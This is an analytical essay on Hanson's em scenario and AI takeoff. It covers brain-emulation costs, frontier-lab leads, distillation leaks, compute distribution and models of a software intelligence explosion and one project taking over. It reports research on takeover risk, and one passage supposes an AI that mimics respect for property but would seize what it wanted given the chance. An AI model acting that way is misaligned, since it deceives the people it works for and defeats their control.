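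Kulveit and colleagues answer the appeal to history by arguing that governments and economies have done terrible things, but have always depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy that ran without people could keep running even if it failed to meet those needs.

Hanson's blog posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about "cultural drift", in which a society's values change without enough feedback to correct its mistakes. In one, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless they find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. Hanson therefore fears cultural decay from too little selection, whereas Bostrom fears that strong selection will eliminate what makes life good.

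### If everyone agreed on the facts

Better evidence could narrow most of these disputes, but each contains a judgment of value that evidence can't settle.

| Dispute | Facts that would help | Judgment that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Em welfare | How ems feel, and whether heavily edited minds are conscious | Whether contentment is enough for a good life |
| Space colonization | How many generations it takes, and whether anyone can enforce property rights | How much freedom to give up to avoid waste |
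| A singleton | How often unified governments collapse or become tyrannies, and whether one can form without war | How much risk of permanent tyranny to accept in order to prevent war and slavery |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whether owners and voters keep real control after human labor loses its value | Whether it matters that humans steer, if their successors flourish |

Shulman pointed out another difference in values in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. To him, Hanson seemed to care more about total welfare and Yudkowsky more about the average. Imagine one world with 10 billion people whose lives each score 50 on some scale, and another with a trillion ems whose lives each score 1. The em world has twice the total welfare and a fiftieth of the average. Two people could agree on these numbers and still choose different worlds. A singleton could limit the population to keep the average high,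 but nobody could do that in Hanson's competitive economy.

Shulman also thought that uncertainty about morality favors a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself if its members change their minds, but nobody can recall a wave of colonists. This holds only if the singleton remains willing to dissolve. One that had settled on the wrong values and could prevent every threat to its supremacy would be as hard to undo as the colonization.

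## Whether emulations come first, and whether the argument needs them

Hanson's scenario assumes that ems arrive before any other machine can do most human jobs. That was a reasonable assumption in 2016, but AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation. If AI systems take over human work first, his case against a single ruler has to hold for them as well.

### Why Hanson expected ems first

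Hanson worked in AI research before he became an economist. He later asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to cover the whole distance. Hanson thought the computers, scans and cell models needed for ems would probably be ready within about a century.

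In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson added that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones. He also distrusted researchers' forecasts of human-level AI in about 50 years, because they gave different answers when the question was reworded, for example to ask when most people would lose their jobs.

In *Researcher returns diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is about twenty doublings. In an em economy that doubled every month, twenty doublings would take less than two years. The centuries of AI research he estimated would therefore fit, or nearly fit, inside the age of em, which he expects to last only a year or two.

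AI progress overtook this forecast within a decade. Hanson had treated each subfield of AI as advancing separately at a steady pace, but large language models advanced many subfields at once, and the same model can now translate, write programs and answer legal questions. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an essay written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed that ems were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

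### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a wiring diagram that shows which neurons in a brain connect to which. Researchers have finished complete ones for only a few small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues described the state of the field in 2025:

| Animal | Wiring diagram | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, for about ten individuals | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
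| Fruit fly | Complete, for a female brain and a male brain and nerve cord | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Imaged, with tracing under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Patches of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain | Human-sized networks of very simplified neurons |

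The map of the male fly's central nervous system appeared in a journal in September 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) counts 166,691 neurons in it. The map is the largest of a brain to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how researchers turn such a map into a running model. In the simplest version, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

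w_ij = k · A_ij

Here A_ij is the number of synapses between the two neurons, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and k is one constant for the whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, which is the same for every neuron. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain this way in 2024, and found k by trial and error. The model could predict which neurons respond to tastes and which pathways control feeding and grooming, even though the map does not include how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take, or how one cell's electrical properties differ from another's.

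In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, activity spreads through the brain model, and a few output neurons trigger walking, turning, grooming or feeding. Software already trained to imitate flies then moves the legs.

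*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could replace the brain model. If the script told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk, the video would look much the same. The video therefore can't show whether the brain model works. Eon's engineers admit that they chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that their fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

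The lack of learning is the most serious gap for Hanson's purposes. Brains learn by strengthening and weakening synapses over minutes and hours, and by growing and removing them over days and weeks. A connectome records the synapses at one moment, and the usual methods destroy the tissue, so nobody can check later how the same synapse changed. Modelers therefore treat the connections as constants, which means the model can react to its surroundings but can't form a lasting memory.

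An em of this kind would be useless as a worker. Most of the savings in Hanson's economy come from training an em before copying her, and an employer could not train this one. Even a spur that lasts one workday has to remember in the afternoon what she did in the morning.

To add learning, researchers need to know the rules by which each type of neuron changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, considers ways to find them, such as growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and taking them apart at set times to see what has changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. Drugs, hormones and lost sleep all affect memory by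 acting on the machinery these rules describe, so an em with slightly wrong rules might slowly turn into a different person.

Hanson said the transition to ems would be narrow and unexpected if cell models came last, which now looks like the most likely order. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map the wiring of ever-larger brains, while recordings of individual cells' activity in those brains remain sparse for the foreseeable future. Even in small animals, no method has captured the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons at once. If the right cell model suddenly appeared when scans were already routine, the first group to have it could gain the kind of lead that worried Hanson. The change would be less abrupt if computers were expensive, because the group could afford to run only a few ems at first.

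### When the first ems might arrive

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade. Each project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that if one of these projects succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

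These dates depend partly on money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Related fields are getting more money, but it doesn't always bring progress toward ems. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model that learns to predict brain data could be useful in medicine without reproducing the process that generates the data. Such a model would be a simulation, not an emulation, by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

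The scan itself would be a very large manufacturing job. An electron microscope can resolve every synapse, but only after the brain is cut into 30 to 40 million slices. djbinder calculates that one machine would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain, and that enough machines to do it quickly would cost around $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue to at least 16 times its width, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. With the fastest available optics, 16,000 of these microscopes might finish in a year for about $4 billion. Tracing the neurons in the images used to look even harder than taking them. Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing of a single mouse brain. AI has since cut the errors so much that, in small volumes of mouse brain, checking costs about as much as imaging.

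djbinder expects AI that matches humans generally within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so ems would come second. Such an AI could speed up the software and the planning, but neurons would still take one to three months to mature in a dish, and someone would still have to test the method on mice. djbinder puts the delay at six months if everything works the first time, and more likely over a year. Research on ems could also help AI arrive sooner. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that people who learn how parts of the brain compute may use those parts in AI before anyone can run a whole brain.

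### What an em would cost to run

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. djbinder estimates that storing their current state takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes of memory, depending on how many weak synapses engineers can safely leave out. An H100, a standard recent AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 of these chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. These figures are rough, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices that derive them.

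Speed has a separate limit, because all the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next. The model updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time, so at human speed the chips have 100 microseconds for each update. At five times human speed they have 20, and updating the neurons alone takes about 11. At ten times human speed they would have only 10, which is too short even for the neurons.

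The book's economy needs something very different. The right-hand column uses djbinder's middle estimate of 20,000 chips per em:

| | Hanson's typical em | An em on 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,000 times human | Up to about 5 times human |
| Cost of an hour's thinking | Below human wages | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| Number running | Billions, perhaps trillions | About 2,000, on all the world's AI chips |

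A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the em costs 40 to 200 times as much. No employer would hire the em, and the copying that drives wages down would never begin.

But nobody expects ems in 2026. Hanson assumed in his growth model that computer prices halve every two years. If they did until 2048, around Schons's date for the first human emulation, they would fall about 2,000-fold, and an hour that costs $40,000 today would cost about $20. Engineers might also find a simpler model of the neuron that works just as well. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher, estimated that the brain does roughly a thousandth of the computing that detailed simulations use. To reach that figure, engineers would have to know which details they can drop.

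Speed will be harder to improve. A kilo-em, running at a thousand times human speed, would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update, in which light travels 30 meters. Hanson assumes that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, but once the delay between chips uses up that time, spending more on chips doesn't make the em faster. A kilo-em would need much more compact hardware, probably built specially for emulating brains. Slower ems could still push wages down to subsistence, but an economy of ems at five times human speed would probably not much resemble the one in the book.

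The cost of scanning affects who can compete. If a scan costs $4 billion and the clan grows to a million copies, the scan adds $4,000 to the cost of each copy, which is very little for a worker who never retires. But starting a thousand clans at that price would cost $4 trillion. Reusing the microscopes would make later scans much cheaper. Until then, only governments and the largest companies could start a clan, and the free entry that Hanson's wage argument relies on would exist only for copies of people already scanned.

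Cheaper computers would not help ems compete with AI, because AI would run on the same computers. The 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Such a model can write a short memo for a few cents, while an em would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. Falling prices could therefore make ems cheaper than humans and still leave them far more expensive than AI. In that case the few ems would be people someone wanted for their own sake or trusted for their judgment, and they would not set wages.

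### If the workers are AI systems

Hanson has long treated ems as only one possible form of advanced AI. In his 2023 post "AI Risk, Again", he expected the world to move to a much faster-growing economy sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, which might be ems or something more alien. He does think the difference matters. In his essay from the GPT-3 period, he wrote that the em world contains "much more of what most of us would count as human value". He was still discussing the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

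Copying carries over to AI easily, since a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for, without needing a volunteer or a scan. The wage argument also carries over, because Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can do human jobs. But while an em earns a wage and may own things, payment for an AI system's work goes to whoever owns the model and the chips. Humans would start out owning all the AI workers, which makes their property safer than in Hanson's scenario for as long as the workers obey.

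Hanson's case for competition applies less fully to AI that isn't emulated from human brains. His thousand clans can coexist only because no one person is best at everything. An AI developer can train one model in both law and plumbing, and the best model could take over one occupation after another. Many owners might still compete, but the variety of human talent would no longer guarantee it.

Copies of one AI model also resemble Shulman's superorganisms more closely than copies of one person do. Hanson expects copies of an em to drift apart, but an AI model usually stops changing once training ends, so a million copies can work for months without diverging. The developer can train the next version on records of all their work. The result could be a single power with a human at its head, though teams of AI agents still have trouble coordinating.

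Human motives may not carry over to AI systems that aren't emulations. Hanson could apply economics and psychology to ems because an em would act as the original person would, even in untested circumstances. An em would also start with that person's habits and friends. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says that language models are "brain simulators" in a sense, because they reproduce some human behavior by other means. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An AI system might similarly imitate people's respect for contracts and property in ordinary business, but nobody could infer from this how it would behave if it had the chance to take what it wanted.

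The last difference is that developers can make only small tweaks to Hanson's ems but can redesign every part of an AI system. This brings back the feedback loop that Yudkowsky worried about and removes Hanson's reason to expect that improvements would soon become scarce.

Hanson's case is stronger in one respect if AI of another kind comes before ems. A half-finished AI system can already do useful work, so developers sell it, customers learn what it can do, and rivals see what to imitate, whereas a half-finished em is worth almost nothing, so the first working one could arrive with little warning. Hanson's arguments that progress comes in small steps and that innovations leak were always about AI in general, so they don't depend on ems. But the number of powers that could compete would depend on how many groups could afford to train a model nearly as good as the best, rather than on how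 many talented people agreed to a scan.

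## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows about leads and leakage

By the end of 2025, at least five companies could afford to train a model close to the best: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Other developers, many of them Chinese, followed some months behind. The record of all these developers is the best evidence so far on whether one project can pull away from the rest, and we can also use it to check several predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky made in 2008.

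### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson predicted the role of computing power better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, beat its rivals largely because its developers wrote it to run on graphics chips, so they could train a much larger neural network in about a week. Over the following years the computing used in large training runs doubled roughly every six months.

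Yudkowsky's defenders answer that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips, because without the papers they wouldn't have known what to do with the chips. Yudkowsky attributes the dependence on computing power to the limits of human researchers. He may be right, but nobody can check that yet, and anyone who had planned around his view in 2008 would have been badly surprised by how much computing power mattered.

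Hanson's prediction about how far AI improvements would spread was also more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky thought AI designs would differ so much that improvements would stay with the project that made them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs did after an early period of steam and electric models. AI designs have converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so a better way to train one language model often works for a rival's model or for image models too. What a model has learned is harder to share. Developers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained model. Otherwise they train one model on the other's answers, or start again.

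Yudkowsky was right to doubt hand-built knowledge. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a decades-long project to enter facts about the world into a database as logical statements. Yudkowsky dismissed most of it as "bogus". Language models, which learned from ordinary text, now far surpass Cyc.

The two men's supporters disagree most about generality. Yudkowsky has said, fairly, that GPT-3 counts against Hanson, who expected AI to need separate work in each domain. But in the debate Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would be general, which is different from predicting that a simple design would be enough to produce it. Language models also need a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's claim that accumulated human knowledge would matter more than clever design. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying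 any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools.

Some of the predictions are too vague to score. Yudkowsky thought about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human ability, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. Others describe the same step as one old idea with far more computing power, which is harder to count in favor of either man. The prediction that matters most for a singleton is that one AI would race ahead of the world within weeks or hours. It concerns a time when AI does its own research, so accurate predictions about the years before then are only indirect evidence about it.

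### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of leads compare closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November.

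How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A larger gap on the private tests suggests that some open models owe part of their scores to practice on public questions. Computer security is another special case, for which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more.

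| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many abilities | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many abilities | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
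| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

The leading companies are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data for the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, and the margins of error overlap. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace the four-point spread represents roughly four months of progress.

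These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so its estimate may be too low. Its data include a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that is marked as unreleased and has no score. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead over a rival that releases models immediately is three months longer than the public record shows.

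The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. A follower that is four months behind and improves half as fast needs eight months, and by then the leader will have improved further. Nearly all published figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, which is another problem with using them to predict a race.

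Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single number, because that hides which abilities open models have matched. He still expects open models to keep chasing closed ones indefinitely. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle that has begun three times, first with large-scale training, then with models that reason step by step, and then with models that act as agents. Each time, one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close most of the gap. This is close to what Hanson predicted for the first em, though his guess of a one-year lead looks slightly too long.

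### How advances reach rivals

The followers have kept up despite having far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses three ways a company could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

A small developer could invent better methods than the leaders, and scarcity does push small developers to be efficient. But testing ideas takes chips, and the richest companies can hire the best people. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, one of the strongest Chinese developers.

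A trailing company could copy the leaders' methods, learning them from published papers, gossip or new employees. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Knowing that a method works is a large part of what a rival needs to reproduce it. But copying also helps the leaders, who read the same papers and hire staff from smaller companies. And a rival that learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it.

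The third way is to train on the leader's answers, loosely called distillation. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and Google has made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works.

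Distilled copies lose more of the original model's ability the smaller they are. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while copies with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62%, 49% and 34%. A new model also seems to need a lot of its own trial and error to reason across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

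Neither side described this kind of leak in 2008. A commenter told Hanson then that a program can stay on its owner's server, where outsiders can't study it. Language models do stay there, but rivals can learn a little from every answer the company sells. Hanson's claim that selling leads to leaks is therefore stronger for language models than for ems, since an em lawyer's advice would not teach anyone how to build an em. However, a company could stop this leak by reserving its best model for its own staff or a few trusted customers, which would leave rivals only the older model to learn from.

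### Who has the chips

If computing power decides who stays near the front, its distribution limits how many powers there can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest developers were using in December 2025, counted as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
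| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

By the best estimates, the first has less than three times as much as the fifth. Google DeepMind may in fact have been ahead of OpenAI. All of them are growing fast, and OpenAI's total rose about seventeenfold in two years.

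None of the five is close to owning the world's supply of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of it probably goes to other uses. If the five together use less than half, OpenAI, with 28% of their combined total, uses less than about 14% of the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very few chips. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, some of which compete with them, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Hanson argued that it is hard to displace people you depend on, and a developer depends heavily on companies that can switch off its servers.

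The companies that own AI computing are a more concentrated group. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But which single site is the largest keeps changing. The record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites built for SpaceX, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held the record.

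The difference between countries is much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarized a study of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Researchers tracked its construction in satellite images and used details such as vapor over the cooling towers to judge whether a building was in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the equivalent of 81,000 H100s was running there in August 2026, at a cost of $6.4 billion, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest site kept doubling every seven months, Horinger would be much further behind by then.

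Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, that ByteDance may use. It has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, with plans for 388,000 by late 2027. But the shortage starts with chip production, because Huawei has trouble getting enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than the sites in China provide.

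Computing power is spread among several American companies and scarce almost everywhere else. This is good evidence against a takeover by a small team with a clever idea, but weaker evidence against a takeover by a government, which could seize or direct several of those companies at once.

### How much of the research AI does

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI doing AI research, which has begun to happen. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, until 2023 the company's staff wrote code and documents much as people did at any technology company. Over the next two years they used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that each version of Claude might soon build the next one without human involvement (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*,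 2026).

*RSI Is the New AGI*, whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, describes Anthropic's three scenarios. In one, AI stays below the best human engineers. In another, AI improves itself. In the third, which Anthropic considers most likely, AI keeps speeding up the engineering while people direct the research. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of self-improvement in its systems. Both companies know their own work best, but they also sell the systems they describe.

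A researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still wait a week for an experiment, so counting lines of code would not show how much faster research goes. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tries to measure results instead. METR collected records of progress on many problems and looked for a change of slope, taking January 2026 as the date when an effect of AI might first be visible. A discovery counts whether AI made it alone or only helped. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The method covers only public knowledge, so it would miss a speedup inside a company that kept its discoveries secret, which is the case that matters most for a takeover.

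*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the number of AI workers developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, 10-fold from lower running costs and 2.5-fold from more chips. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends continue, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in the year after AI systems first contribute as much research as people do. Forethought concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

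But most of that growth needs hardware. Forethought ties the 10-fold fall in running costs to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in the computing used for training and a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. Only the gain from algorithms could continue at a company that had stopped adding chips. Rivals can see growth that depends on buying more chips, and they can buy chips too. A company could pull away suddenly and in private only if its software improved itself fast enough on the chips the company already had.

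### Whether software can improve itself fast enough

Economists write the returns to research as r, where doubling total research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Software is more efficient when a developer needs less computing to reach a given ability. This r plays the same part as *a* in Shulman's model, so an explosion needs r above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. When they used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, their central estimates were above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The uncertainty was very large, and the estimates straddled 1. Their second method looks at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025:

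r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_K of spending on computing, and g_L of staff. The weight ε is the share of research spending that goes to computing, about two-thirds. Efficiency was growing about 3-fold a year, spending on computing 3.7-fold, and staff 2.3-fold. These equal continuous growth rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, so r is about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

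This assumes that computing and researchers grow together. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers rises sharply while the number of chips stays the same. Ho and Whitfill show that in a standard model this means multiplying r by 1 − ε, or about a third, which puts all their estimates below 1.

The result also depends on how fast software has really been improving, and nobody knows that very well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had pointed out that the older figure of 3-fold was probably too low, which makes an explosion look more likely. Putting the newer range into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives:

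| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if computing grows too | r if the chips stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With a fixed supply of chips, only the top of the range leads to an explosion. The calculation is rough, though. It counts OpenAI's staff and computing but not the academic research that OpenAI also used. Including that research, which grows more slowly, would raise r. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous.

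Whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends most on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for one. Researchers must be able to substitute for computing, and AI must improve itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company gets a hundred times as many AI researchers but no new chips, and that researchers and chips contribute equally to output at the start. If researchers substitute easily for chips (an elasticity of substitution of 2), research output rises about 30-fold. At an elasticity of 1, it rises 10-fold. At 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers can never more than double it.

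More efficient software does let the same chips run more experiments, but this works best for small experiments, which can mislead. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company has to run large tests to find out which ideas still work, and some tests have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Epoch AI's author leans against a software explosion after weighing these points, but still gives about a 15% chance to efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year. Tadepalli's simulations, which leave out the cost of experiments, had produced an explosion about half the time. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Until someone runs that experiment at a realistic scale, confidence in either answer isn't justified.

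### Architecture and hardware again

Judged by the same evidence, Hanson's claim in *The Age of Em* that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware has held up very well. His claim that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to AI has not held up, at least in the form he gave it.

Epoch AI discusses an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who trained a modern transformer and an older design, the LSTM, with various amounts of computing. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing to do equally well at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, the scale of much larger models, implies an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but this is a long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18. Most of that advantage comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size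 of a model and the amount of data it learns from. The many smaller improvements add little.

If the pattern is right, a single idea can be worth thousands of times more than Hanson's account suggests, but only to someone with enormous computing power. A small team with few chips that discovered the transformer in secret would have gained a factor of about six. Hanson's conclusion about small teams therefore still holds, even though one of his reasons for it fails. But a large company could discover the next such idea, keep it private and apply it at full scale at once.

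Better training data may explain as much of the progress as better algorithms do. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples that other models write. This fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Such data also spreads easily to rivals, since many of them can buy it from the same suppliers or extract it from a competitor's model.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

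Several companies have competed closely throughout the largest investment boom in the history of AI. This is evidence against the view that one project would leave the others behind as soon as AI became commercially useful. But people still directed the research during this period, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the help companies got from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Epoch AI expects that to change within a few years, and thinks the gap between companies with many chips and those with few could then widen even if their shares of the chips stay the same.

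For several speeds of progress, the table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be than that of a rival on the same path four months behind, or eight months behind if the leader also keeps its best model private for another four:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Four months ahead | Eight months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 10-fold | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
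| 50-fold | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 100,000-fold | 46 times | 2,200 times |

At the current best guess of 10-fold, a rival four months behind could catch up by using a little over twice as many chips. In the last row, no company could catch up this way, because the largest developer has less than three times as many chips as the fifth-largest. A four-month lead, which looks like close competition in 2026, would then be an overwhelming advantage in software, though the leader would still need time to turn it into factories or weapons.

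Leaks would also have to speed up to keep such a race even, and the kinds that matter most today probably wouldn't get faster. A rival needs months to copy a released model's methods, and about three months to train a new model. Both are slow when efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year, though stealing the model itself would be fast enough.

A leader that wanted to close the fastest legal leak would have to stop selling access to its best model. Hanson's view that revenue is irresistible has some support, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 and rents nearly all of it. But a company can cover that expense by selling last year's model while using its newest one to develop the next.
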